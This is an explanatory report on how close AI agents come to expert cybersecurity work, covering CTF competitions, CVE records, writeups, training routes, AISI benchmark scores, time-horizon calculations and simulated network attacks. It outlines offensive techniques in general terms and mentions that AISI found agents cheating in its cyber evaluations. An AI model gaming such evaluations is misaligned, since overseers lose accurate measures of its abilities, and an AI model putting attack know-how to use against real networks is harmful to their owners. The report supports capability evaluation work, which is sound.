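# Whether AI can reach expert-level cybersecurity work, and what public security material contributes to it

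## What security experts do, what they publish, and what "expert level" can mean

Cybersecurity is the work of finding out how people could misuse computer systems, and of preventing, detecting and repairing that misuse. Its practitioners publish an unusual amount of what they learn, sometimes including the code that breaks a product. Language models can now do part of this work. They are programs trained on very large amounts of text and code to predict what comes next, and that training text includes much of what practitioners put online. This raises the questions of how close the models come to human experts and how much of their ability comes from the published material. The second question matters in practice because security researchers could publish less and AI developers could train on less of what is published.

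### The work

Some specialists look for vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software or its configuration that let someone do what they should not be able to do. They read code and run tools that feed a program millions of malformed inputs until something breaks. Writing an exploit, the code or sequence of steps that makes use of a flaw, is a separate skill and often the harder one. Modern browsers and operating systems have layers of protection, so a single memory error may only crash the program, and the exploit writer may have to combine several flaws to get further. Penetration testers attack a client's network with the client's permission. They look for a way in, collect passwords, move from machine to machine and write up what they found. They mostly look for old flaws and careless settings, and few need a new flaw to succeed.

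Reverse engineers work out what a program does when they do not have its source code, as is usual with malicious software. Cryptanalysts look for weaknesses in ciphers or, much more often, in how programmers implement sound ones.

On the defending side, developers have to fix vulnerabilities without breaking anything customers rely on. Analysts watch logs and network traffic for the few events among millions that point to an intruder. When they find an intruder, incident responders work out what the intruder accessed or changed, shut the intruder out and restore the systems. Attackers often know within seconds whether an attempt worked, but defenders seldom get such clear feedback. This difference affects AI too, because AI is easiest to train and test on tasks where a program can check the result.

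### One flaw from discovery to writeup

Suppose a company sells MeterDesk, a fictional billing portal that several hundred water utilities have installed. When a customer logs in, the address of her billing page ends in her account number. If she changes the last digit, she sees a stranger's bill, because the server checks that she is logged in but not that the account is hers.

The missing check is the vulnerability. The exploit is the changed digit, or a short script that goes through the account numbers and saves every bill. The patch, the maker's fix, adds the missing check, which is a single comparison. The flaw is a zero-day while the maker does not know about it or has had no time to fix it. After disclosure it is an N-day, and it remains dangerous at every utility that has not installed the patch.

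Disclosure usually produces an entry on the CVE list (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures), the public catalogue of known flaws. The product's maker or a security research organisation typically assigns the entry, according to the notes to *Cyber vulnerabilities*, the research group Epoch AI's running count of the list. An entry holds only an identifier, a brief description and references, and leaves out fixes and detailed technical information, according to the CVE Program's *Frequently Asked Questions*. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) can add a severity score, the type of weakness and the affected versions. Someone looking up MeterDesk would learn that versions before 4.2 let customers read each other's bills.

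A writeup is a published account of how someone found and exploited a flaw, or solved a competition challenge. The person who found this flaw might describe spending a day on the login form without success, noticing the number in the address, testing it with two accounts of her own, and then guessing that the same programmer had made the same mistake in the page that downloads receipts. Besides learning that the flaw existed, which the CVE record also shows, a reader can learn from the writeup how to look for the next one.

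### Competitions

Much of this second kind of writing comes from capture-the-flag competitions, or CTFs, in which players break deliberately flawed systems to obtain a secret string, the flag. The security conference DEF CON has run a famous one since 1996, according to *CTF Events* (Janse van Rensburg and Baker, 2021), a study for the EU's cybersecurity agency. In the usual format, called "jeopardy", each team gets the same set of separate challenges and earns points for each flag. Many organisers set each challenge's point value at the end of the competition, using the number of teams that solved it as a measure of its difficulty.

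The categories loosely match the professions. Web challenges put a flaw in a site, and MeterDesk would make an easy web challenge. In binary exploitation, which players call "pwn", the player has to find inputs that make a program on a remote server misbehave. Reverse engineering challenges give the player a compiled program with the flag somewhere in its logic. Cryptography challenges involve a badly built cipher or protocol, and forensics challenges involve a damaged file, a disk image or a recording of network traffic.

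A second format, attack-defence, is closer to the whole job. Schneider, Neef and Koch (2026) describe it in *Poster*, which looks back on twenty years of running a university team in Berlin. Every team gets an identical machine with around eight flawed services and must patch its own while attacking everyone else's, in rounds over about eight hours. Jeopardy events usually last 24 to 48 hours, are cheaper to host and now outnumber the others. Janse van Rensburg and Baker concede that jeopardy is more of a game and less like realistic security work. Players also know that the organisers planted a flaw and that a solution exists, while a researcher studying a real product has no such assurance.

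After a competition, players traditionally publish writeups, but the habit may be weakening. Schneider and colleagues counted the writeups on the main public site for their own yearly competition and found eleven for 2019, four for 2021, one for 2025 and none for the years between. They say players now share more of them in closed groups such as Discord servers. One competition is a small sample, but they have watched the scene for two decades and report the same trend generally.

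### The public stock

CTFtime keeps the calendar and team rankings for CTF competitions, along with an index of writeups by competition, task and team. It recorded 192 online competitions from January to August 2025, according to *CTFusion* (2026), a paper on testing agents with CTFs. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) collected 8,361 writeups from the site. The writeups vary a good deal in quality. *Cyber-Zero* (2025), another training project, found that many entries held little more than a pointer to another site, and kept 6,188 writeups after filtering and removing competitions that appear in its tests. Those cover 4,610 problems from 543 competitions, according to *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (2026).

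The challenges themselves tend to disappear when the organisers shut down their servers. *CTF Archive* (Gupta, Gabani and colleagues, 2025) describes an effort at Arizona State University to keep them playable in a browser, which had preserved more than 650 at the time. By October 2026, the collection's page on the university's teaching site, pwn.college's *CTF Archive*, listed 776 challenges from 108 competition editions. Carnegie Mellon's picoCTF, aimed at students, has 561 problems and more than a million registered users, according to CyLab Security Academy's *Skill or Shortcut*.

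The CVE list is far larger and growing fast. NVD's *Vulnerabilities*, the technical guide to the US database, put the total at 329,782 records in January 2026. Epoch AI counted 106,057 new ones from January to November 2026, against 42,369 in the same months of 2025, so the total must now be above 430,000. These counts are an imperfect measure of distinct flaws. jericho.blog's *What do 2025 CVE numbers mean* (2026) points out that researchers can obtain separate entries for the same flaw and that nobody in the system checks for duplicates. Some totals also include records that the programme later rejected, and in 2024 Linux developers began assigning entries to thousands of routine bug fixes. The records may also be getting less detailed. NIST, the US standards agency that runs the NVD, now prioritises some entries over others when adding scores and other detail, and announced that it would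 move its backlog from before March 2026 into a category called "Not Scheduled".

OffSec, a security training company, maintains the *Exploit Database* (Exploit-DB), a free archive of working exploits and the vulnerable software they target. The CVE list omits this material. Exploit-DB's contributors draw on direct submissions, mailing lists and other public sources.

Bug bounty programmes, in which companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, generate another large body of writing. HackerOne's *Security Research Report 2026* (2026) draws on 92,194 valid reports and $89.1 million in payments on its platform from July 2025 to June 2026. The companies have a say in whether a report is published, and many reports never are. Research blogs and conference talks have no central register, so nobody knows how many there are. They matter more than their volume suggests because researchers often describe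 new techniques there first.

### What stays private

Exploit brokers buy zero-days and resell them, mostly to governments. A zero-day loses its value once the software's maker learns of it, so brokers have a strong reason not to publish. Intelligence agencies and militaries build their own tools, which outsiders see when someone leaks them or a defender catches one in use. Penetration testers' reports to clients are probably the best descriptions of how real company networks fail, but confidentiality agreements cover nearly all of them.

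Some knowledge of security flaws stays private only for a while. Trend Micro, a security company, collects flaws from outside researchers and reports them to the makers of the affected products. Its *Making sense of the vulnpocalypse* reports that the company's customers get a head start averaging 115 days before the maker's patch. The figure comes from a vendor advertising its product, but it gives an idea of how long some people can know about a flaw before others do.

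Experts also make judgements that nobody writes down, such as which of forty strange behaviours to spend an afternoon investigating, or when to give up on a promising lead. Good writeups do record dead ends, but their writers already know the answer, so the account is more orderly than the work was. Public material is therefore weighted towards puzzles with solutions and flaws with patches, and it is weakest on long operations inside real networks.

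### How an agent works, and how text reaches it

A language model by itself only produces text. Developers turn it into an agent by adding software, called a scaffold, that gives it tools, memory and a command line. The model writes a command, the scaffold runs it on an isolated machine and returns the output, and the model uses that output to choose the next step. This continues until the agent submits an answer or reaches a limit, which Zhuo and colleagues set at 40 turns. The full record of reasoning, commands and outputs is called a trajectory. A score therefore measures the model and the scaffold together. After the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks improving a scaffold, the same model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly ten percentage points, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*.

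Pretraining is the first way a writeup can reach the model. The developer gathers an enormous amount of text and code and adjusts the model's parameters, often hundreds of billions of numbers, until the model predicts each next fragment well. If the MeterDesk writeup is included, it shifts those numbers very slightly. The model can later reproduce text almost word for word if it appeared in many copies. From a page that appears once, the model is more likely to learn something general, such as a tendency to test the numbers in web addresses. Leading developers do not publish lists of their pretraining text, so outsiders can rarely confirm that a particular writeup was included.

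In fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as writeups or trajectories in which an agent succeeded. The set can be very small compared with pretraining data. Zhuo and colleagues, for example, used 486 trajectories.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards doesn't need worked solutions. The model attempts a task many times, a program checks whether each attempt succeeded, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. CTFs suit this method because a flag is either right or wrong. The security community contributes the challenges, each with a vulnerable program and a checker, and a developer could still use them after excluding every writeup from the training data.

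An agent can also read during the task, either by searching the web or by using a document that the person running it provides. Zhuo and colleagues found writeups matching 150 of their 658 challenges and supplied them as hints, with the flags removed. This kind of reading doesn't change the model's parameters. It is also the quickest of the routes, because an agent can use a flaw's description on the day someone publishes it, even long after pretraining ended.

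### Five meanings of "expert level"

People who say that AI has reached expert level in security may mean any of five achievements, and a system can manage one without the others.

When people call an AI system "expert level", they often mean that it solves tasks that experts rate as expert. AISI, for instance, reserves its top tier for tasks that typically require more than ten years of experience. These ratings measure how hard a task is for people, which may not match how hard it is for a model. A challenge may defeat most people because it depends on an obscure detail of an old file format, which a model may have memorized. Worse, the training data may contain the test's questions or answers, a problem known as contamination. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* raises a subtler version of this problem, in which an agent trained and tested on challenges from the same competitions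 may improve only because it has become familiar with the format.

Others use "expert level" to mean completing tasks that take an expert many hours. The usual measure is the time horizon, which is how long a task can be, in human expert time, for a model to complete it at a stated success rate, commonly 50 percent. Long tasks require an agent to keep track of what it has tried and recover from its own mistakes. Short puzzles hardly test these skills, but cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practising multi-step attacks, do. However, the hours are often estimates, as they are at AISI, and ten hours of tedious work count the same as ten hours of hard thought.

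Competitions used to offer a seemingly more decisive test, with AI agents and experts working on the same problems under the same time limit. Schneider and colleagues report that agents have shown they can win these competitions. However, the results are becoming less useful for comparing AI with humans because many teams now use agents themselves. A former player on a top-ten team argues in kabir.au's *The CTF scene is dead* (2026) that open scoreboards no longer measure human skill cleanly. The security firm OtterSec adds in *Announcing the Save CTFs Fund* that once AI solves nearly everything in a jeopardy event, the remaining differences come down to luck or to who paid for more computation.

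A fourth standard is whether professionals act on the results, as when a maker ships a patch or a defender disconnects a machine because an agent raised the alarm. This is hard to fake and needs no answer prepared in advance, but it is a weak measure of difficulty. The MeterDesk flaw would get a patch and a CVE record, though a student could find it in an afternoon. An agent might also crack a cipher puzzle that takes a specialist twenty hours, and no one outside the competition would have reason to care.

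The most demanding meaning of "expert level" is producing new research, such as a technique or a class of flaw that nobody had described before and that other researchers then take up. Such work cannot be checked against a known answer, so peers have to judge it, which can take years. A model cannot copy a new result, because no writeup of it exists yet. But human researchers build new techniques largely from published ones, so novelty alone does not show how much a model relied on public material.

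## Scores on separate tasks and the length of task a model can finish

The simplest test of an AI system's security skill is a single CTF challenge on an isolated machine, with nobody defending it. Most quoted scores come from collections of these challenges. They are cheap to run and a program can mark them, so testers have been able to repeat them on new models for several years.

### How a single-task test runs

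The tester starts a machine containing the flawed program, tells the agent what to look for and runs the scaffold. A program checks any flag that the agent submits. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes AISI tests in which an attempt could use up to 50 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. Text counts towards the limit each time it is read, so an agent that rereads a long history uses up tokens on it at every step. When the history is too long for the model to read at once, the scaffold replaces the older part with a summary. The agent finds out whether it has succeeded but gets no hints about partial progress.

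A model chooses its words partly at random, so it can solve a challenge on one attempt and fail on the next. AISI therefore repeats each task, five times in most of its recent tests. Testers call the average success rate of a single attempt pass@1, and the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds pass@k. If an agent made n attempts at a task and c of them succeeded, the usual estimate is

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

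where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. Take an agent that solved a task in two of five attempts. Its pass@1 is 40 percent. There are ten ways to choose three attempts from the five, and only one of the ten consists entirely of failures, so its pass@3 is 90 percent.

Which score matters depends on the consequences of a failed attempt. Someone attacking a copy of a program on her own computer can try a hundred times and needs only one success. An intruder in a monitored network may get caught on the first failure, so pass@1, the success rate on a single attempt, is the better guide. AISI's headline scores are single-attempt averages.

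Extra attempts use tokens that could have gone into one longer attempt. McFadyen and colleagues compared short attempts with one long attempt under a fixed budget, on five tests outside security. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, ten short attempts raised the success rate from 42 to 61 percent. On FrontierMath, a test of advanced mathematics, the gain was only three points, and three of the newer models did worse with ten short attempts than with one long one. Security challenges, like the mathematics problems, require the agent to work with tools over many steps, so one long attempt is probably the better use of a limited budget for them too.

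### Scores on the expert tier

AISI's suite had 95 of these tasks in spring 2026, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. They cover reverse engineering, web exploitation, cryptography, and finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The suite has four tiers, which AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* defines by the experience a person would need. The lowest tier suits a technical person with little security knowledge, such as a data analyst. Apprentice tasks require roughly one to three years of security experience, practitioner tasks three to ten, and expert tasks more than ten.

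On the expert tier, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded in 71.4 percent of attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 68.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 succeeded in 52.4 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in 48.6 percent.

The first two scores are statistically indistinguishable. All four percentages fit whole numbers of successes in 105 attempts (75, 72, 55 and 51), which would be 21 tasks with five attempts each. If so, GPT-5.5 succeeded on three more attempts than Mythos Preview. The margins on their scores, ±8.0 and ±8.7 points, are about what one standard error would be with so few tasks. If the errors are treated as independent, the 2.8-point difference between the scores has a standard error of about 11.8 points (the square root of 8.0² + 8.7²). The comparison is somewhat more precise than that because both models attempted the same tasks, but a three-attempt lead could easily be due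 to chance. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported a score of 73 percent for Mythos Preview in April, which would have put it ahead. The 19-point gap between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 is more likely to be real, though it is only about one and a half standard errors if GPT-5.4's margin is similar.

The change since 2025 is much larger than any of these gaps. No model completed an expert-tier task before April 2025, and in late 2023 models succeeded in under 9 percent of attempts even at apprentice tasks. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success on hard tasks at Irregular, a company that runs its own private security tests on models, rose from almost nothing to roughly 60 percent. Some of the rise in AISI's own results may come from higher token limits, since its expert-tier runs of recent models allowed up to 50 million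 tokens, twenty times the limit in most of its earlier work.

A 71 percent score does not show whether a model is better or worse than an expert, because the tier describes the experience a task requires, not how often people with that experience succeed. AISI also announced in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations, so a captured flag does not always mean the agent solved the task as intended.

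AISI's list of posts up to late October 2026 shows no newer expert-tier scores. The list includes a September test of a later OpenAI model, GPT-6 Astra, but it examined unsanctioned behaviour rather than skill on these tasks.

### Deriving the time horizon

Scores on different test suites cannot be compared, because each score depends on which tasks the testers chose. METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley, proposed measuring models instead by the length of task they can finish, based on how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) timed skilled people on most of a set of 170 tasks, ran models on the same set, and fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate fell as the tasks got longer. AISI has since applied the method to its security suite.

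Let t be the number of minutes a human expert needs for a task, and P(t) the model's chance of completing it. The curve is

P(t) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a − b · log2 t)))

Equivalently, the natural logarithm of the odds of success, ln(P / (1 − P)), equals a − b · log2 t. Here a is the log odds of success on a one-minute task, for which log2 t is zero, and b is how far the log odds fall each time the task doubles in length. Testers choose the a and b that best fit the model's recorded successes and failures.

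At 50 percent success the odds are 1 and their logarithm is 0. Then a = b · log2 t, and the 50 percent horizon is

t = 2^(a/b)

At 80 percent the odds are 4 to 1, so a − b · log2 t must equal ln 4, which is about 1.39. The 80 percent horizon is therefore

t = 2^((a − ln 4)/b)

Suppose a fictional model has a = 4.2 and b = 0.6. Its 50 percent horizon is 2^7, or 128 minutes, and its 80 percent horizon is 2^4.69, or about 26 minutes. Its chance of success is 98.5 percent on a one-minute task and 24 percent on an eight-hour task.

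The 50 percent horizon is 2^(ln 4 / b) times as long as the 80 percent horizon, a ratio that depends only on b and is about five here. That is realistic, since Kwa and colleagues found 80 percent horizons four to six times shorter than 50 percent ones. A model with a 50 percent horizon of two hours can therefore fail one attempt in five at tasks of under half an hour. Kwa and colleagues had too little data to measure 95 percent horizons with any confidence, although many employers would want at least that much reliability before leaving an agent unsupervised.

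The calculation ignores how long the agent itself runs, which may be a fraction of the human time or more than it.

### How fast the horizon has grown

AISI first estimated publicly that the horizon on its security tasks doubled about every eight months. At 50 percent success, the horizon rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. In February 2026 AISI revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, at 80 percent success and with 2.5 million tokens per task, as its post *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* explains. According to the post, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 would, with that budget, succeed 80 percent of the time at tasks that take experts 16 minutes, provided the tasks resemble those in the suite.

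A doubling time of d months means growth by a factor of 2^(12/d) a year, which is about 2.8 for a doubling time of eight months and about 5.9 for 4.7 months. A one-hour horizon would become 8 hours after two years at the slower rate and about 34 hours at the faster one.

The two estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. The eight-month figure uses data going back to early 2023, while the 4.7-month figure starts in late 2024, when developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. Progress may have sped up once, when those models arrived, and then continued at the faster pace.

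Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, were well above both trend lines. AISI could not tell whether they were an isolated jump or the start of a faster trend. The earlier 4.7-month estimate doesn't depend heavily on any one model, since leaving out a single model gives between 4.1 and 5.0 months. According to AISI's *More compute, more capability*, however, newer models do worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 percent of tasks, depending on the suite, and averages of this kind hide those declines.

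Other groups have found a similar pace. Lyptus Research, an AI safety firm, worked with ten security professionals and estimated that the length of task models can finish has doubled every 5.7 months since 2024, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. It estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, given two million tokens, can finish tasks about three hours long with 50 percent success. AISI calculated a doubling time of 4.2 months from METR's results on software tasks. These estimates share a method and many models, so they support each other less than independent measurements would.

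### Whose time, and how testers measure it

The studies agree much less about how long the horizon is at any given date. *AI Task Length Horizons in Offensive Cybersecurity* (Peters, 2025) found a doubling time of around five months, close to the others, but put the horizon of the best mid-2025 models at six minutes, measured at 50 percent success. AISI's figure for the same period and success rate was over an hour.

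Much of that tenfold gap probably comes from the human completion times. Peters relied heavily on "first blood" times from competitions, which record how long the first team took to solve a challenge. A typical expert working alone would need longer, and Peters later agreed that this could have lowered the horizons. AISI timed experts on just over a third of its tasks and asked experts to estimate the rest. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that timings were missing or unusable for 29 percent of the tasks in METR's larger set of 228 software tasks, and that METR used an expert's figure instead.

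Even with careful timing, the measured length of a task depends on which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues gave real maintenance jobs from their own organisation to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code. The models' results were in line with the contractors' times, but worse than the maintainers' times would predict. Security experts who are new to a program are in the same position as the contractors, so a horizon based on such experts' times is of little use for judging how a model compares with someone who has worked on the same product for years.

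If the human times were all wrong by the same factor, the growth rate would not change. For example, if every time in a suite were twice as long as it should be, every model's horizon would double and the doubling time would stay the same. In the formula, log2(2t) is 1 + log2 t, and a different value of a absorbs the extra 1. An error factor that grows with task length is more serious. If experts overestimate the long tasks and get the short ones right, the newest models' horizons come out too long and progress looks faster than it was. AISI also has the fewest timings for the long tasks.

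Nguyen and Fithian question the standard formula's assumption that each doubling in a task's length makes it harder by the same amount. They instead estimated the relationship from the data on METR's tasks and found that difficulty barely rises between about 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs steadily. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has shown that security tasks follow the same pattern. If they do, the growth from a few minutes to half an hour overstated the improvement in skill, and each doubling since then has required more improvement.

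The time a task takes people is only a rough measure of how difficult it is for AI. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) notes that AI still struggles with some simple spatial problems that people solve quickly, but needs only moments for other tasks that would take people an extremely long time.

### What a larger token budget changes

AISI kept to 2.5 million tokens per task to compare new models with old ones. Until late 2025 this low limit made little difference, because agents tended to get stuck early and extra tokens didn't help. In March 2026 AISI and Irregular reported that this had changed. About 8 percent of the AISI tasks they used were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The success rate grew roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling of the tokens added about the same number of percentage points.

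McFadyen and colleagues found that all ten models they examined on AISI's challenges were still improving at 50 million tokens. Scores at that limit are therefore lower bounds on what the models can do, even with the same scaffold. Attempts in the March tests cost about $10 on average, and none cost more than $60.

A low token limit matters most for the time horizon because long tasks need more tokens. Across 78 of its own tasks and 211 of METR's, AISI compared the time humans took with the fewest tokens any agent needed, and found that the two rose roughly in proportion. A fixed limit therefore runs out first on the longest tasks, and the time-horizon fit counts those cut-off attempts as failures. In AISI's simulated network attack, which it estimates would take an expert 20 hours, no model finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

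Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the 80 percent horizon of the best models in AISI's July 2026 analysis from about 2 hours to about 14. Newer models gain more from the extra tokens than older ones do, so the trend for models released over the preceding year was about 60 percent steeper at the larger budget. The 4.7-month doubling time therefore depends partly on the token limit AISI chose, and in this respect it understates how fast the horizon is growing.

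The amount of work a model does per token also varies. In AISI's 2025 tests, its best scaffold reached a 25 percent success rate with about 13 percent of the tokens an unoptimised one needed. Prices differ even more. On tasks that both models always solved, the Chinese open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 a task and Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50, at the developers' advertised prices. Irregular proposes measuring cost per success, which is the cost of all attempts divided by the number that worked. At $10 an attempt and a 25 percent success rate, that would be $40. This figure is easier to compare with a specialist's fee than a token count is, and it shows when further attempts are a waste of money.

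### When the suite runs out of hard tasks

By May 2026, AISI's suite was no longer hard enough to measure the best models properly. Only six of its tasks took experts eight hours or more, and the longest took 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with the 2.5 million token limit. GPT-5.5 solved five of them on every attempt with the same limit, and always solved the sixth once AISI removed it.

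These results are hard to reconcile with the curve. GPT-5.5 failed more than a quarter of its attempts on the expert tier, yet it could solve all the longest tasks. Its failures must have come on shorter tasks, which the formula treats as easier. Within the suite, length was no longer a good guide to difficulty, at least for this model.

Saturation also leaves the estimated horizon with no upper limit, because a larger value of *a* always fits the results better when a model succeeds at every task. AISI reported in May that it could not calculate horizons without the token limit. Its July figure of 14 hours comes from a modified fit that penalises extreme values, which keeps the estimate finite but makes it depend partly on the penalty. The figure is also longer than the longest task AISI had described two months earlier, so it is an extrapolation. METR's chart of software horizons ends at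 the same point, with Mythos in May 2026.

A similar thing happened to challenges that RAND, a US research institute, had used in a study with human participants. Most novices and technically trained users could not solve the harder ones, even with eight hours and the help of chatbots from August 2025. According to RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, people with no security expertise can now solve all of them by using agents.

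The best models still score well below the maximum on some tests. In July 2026 AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, on a new Chinese model. The assessment used ExploitBench, a set of 41 tasks that grades how far an exploit gets towards full control of its target. The leading US models scored 76.2 percent with their safeguards switched off, against 32.2 percent for Kimi K3, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. The US models gained full control in 20 of the 41 tasks and Kimi K3 in none.

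## Attacks on whole networks, simulated and real

Breaking into one machine usually achieves little, because the data an intruder wants is elsewhere on the network. AISI notes that reaching it requires dozens of linked steps and can take human experts hours, days or weeks. Testers run agents on cyber ranges and, occasionally, on real networks to find out whether a model can complete such an operation.

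### Why a chain is harder than its parts

Suppose an attack needs 32 steps and an agent succeeds at each of them 95 percent of the time. If the steps are independent and a single failure ends the attack, the chance of completing all 32 is

0.95^32 ≈ 0.19

or about 19 percent. For an even chance of finishing, the agent would need to succeed at 97.9 percent of steps, and for a nine in ten chance, 99.7 percent.

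On a range where nobody is watching, though, a failed command seldom ends the attack, because the agent can read the error message and try something else. If it gets a second independent try at each step, its chance of passing a step rises to 1 − 0.05², or 99.75 percent, and its chance of completing all 32 rises to about 92 percent. This calculation assumes that the tries are independent, but an agent that has misunderstood the network will probably fail again for the same reason. If there is even one step it can never do, its chance of completing all 32 is zero.

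The steps also have to come in a sensible order. Irregular built a benchmark of long attack scenarios with branching paths to test this. Its *CyScenarioBench* explains that models often do well at a single task, such as analysing a network, but fail when they have to sequence several tasks or fix errors they caused. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* came to a similar conclusion from the published benchmarks. It put success on full networks below 10 percent, a rate that newer models have far exceeded.

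In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the OpenAI model succeeded in 59 percent of attempts on CyScenarioBench, compared with 27 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released in July 2026. Astra solved nine of the ten scenarios at least once. On Irregular's short network attack tasks, Astra scored 100 percent and Sol scored 94 percent.

Errors on single steps can't explain all the remaining failures. If each of 21 steps succeeded 94 percent of the time, about 27 percent of attempts would succeed, which happens to match the older model's result. But at 100 percent per step, GPT-6 Astra's rate on the short tasks, every attempt would succeed, and the model still failed about two in five. The comparison is loose because the short tasks are not the actual steps of the scenarios, but it suggests that much of the remaining difficulty is in planning and recovery, or in skills that the short network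 tasks leave out.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

AISI's first range, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines in four separate sections, or subnets. The agent has to steal data from a protected internal database. According to McFadyen and colleagues, this requires mapping the network, exploiting flaws, stealing passwords, moving between machines and reverse engineering software. The route has 32 steps in nine milestones, and AISI records how far each run gets, so a failed run still provides information. The Decoder reports that AISI now estimates an expert would need about 20 hours to complete the route, up from an earlier estimate of 14. The second range, "Cooling Tower", simulates an attack on an industrial system.

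In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones. AISI reported that a later version of the model then completed it in 6 of 10 attempts. That version also completed Cooling Tower, which no model had done before, in 3 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones in 3 of 10.

Ten attempts per model are too few to rank the two models. If they were equally good, a split at least as uneven as six successes against three would occur by chance about 37 percent of the time. Even a real difference of that size could come from a small difference in reliability per step. In the simple chain without recovery, a 60 percent completion rate corresponds to a 98.4 percent success rate per step, and a 30 percent completion rate to 96.3 percent.

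By summer 2026 the range was no longer difficult for the leading models. GPT-5.6 Sol had the best result, ahead of Claude Mythos 5, and Epoch AI says both can take over the network consistently. Open-weight models were further behind the leading models on the ranges than on separate tasks. China's GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.5, from November 2025, and Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones once in ten attempts, as TechInformed reports.

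Both ranges were easier to attack than real networks because they were small, had no defenders, and gave the agent access that a real intruder would have had to gain. AISI also deliberately built a route to the goal into The Last Ones. An agent on such a range can keep pursuing a weakness it finds, because weaknesses there tend to lead toward the goal.

### Getting in from outside

In June 2026, academic researchers published a test that covered the stage AISI's first ranges had skipped. Tech Times' *AI Hacking Agents Reach 69.3% in New Test* (2026) reports that the researchers ran 19 models against 300 servers, each with one vulnerable service and either one or three secure ones. The agents had ordinary security tools but no information about the target, so they first had to work out which service to attack. The weakest model broke into 10.7 percent of the servers and the strongest into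 69.3 percent.

Every one of those servers could be breached, so 69.3 percent is not an estimate of the share of real servers an agent could breach. The agents also didn't have to move on to a second machine or stay hidden. Even the low end of the results matters to defenders, because an attacker who doesn't care which company she breaks into can run a weak, cheap agent against thousands of targets and accept a failure rate of nearly 90 percent.

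Booz Allen, an American consultancy, tested both stages together on 18 models. According to The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen's own AI threat ranking*, Claude Mythos took administrator control on every attempt when it started with a stolen employee password, and was the only model to take over the network without one. It scored 80, and the second-placed model scored 49. But the ranking depended heavily on the scaffold. Claude Sonnet 5 had come 15th with a score of 13, and when Booz Allen paired it with cheap attack software, the ranking no longer meant much.

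### Zero Energy

AISI's hardest range so far, "Zero Energy", simulates the network of a fictional company doing sensitive commercial research, and has no deliberate route to the goal. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security company, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. AISI announced the results on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

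The network has three parts, for corporate work, management and research. Each has its own system of accounts and permissions, so an administrator's password for one should not work on the others. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the network's protections included a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted traffic between machines, and active endpoint protection, which is software that blocks suspicious activity on a machine.

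The agent started on a machine with standard hacking tools and a network connection but no account on the company's systems. AISI told it only its goal, which was to take control of the Windows machines in the research part and prove it by recovering a scrambled form of the main administrator's password.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 runs. GPT-6 Astra, its predecessor, succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an unrelated infrastructure fault cut off a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time, though AISI thinks it might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompting.

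GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168. GPT-6 Astra's median was 42.6 hours and $429. Many headlines gave the figures for GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours*). Some reports compared those five hours with the five months AISI spent building the network (Thesis9, 2026, *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?*), which doesn't show how long a human attacker would need.

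Twelve successes out of twelve do not establish a success rate of 100 percent. If the true rate is p, the chance of a clean sweep is p^12. Setting that equal to 0.05 gives

p = 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.78

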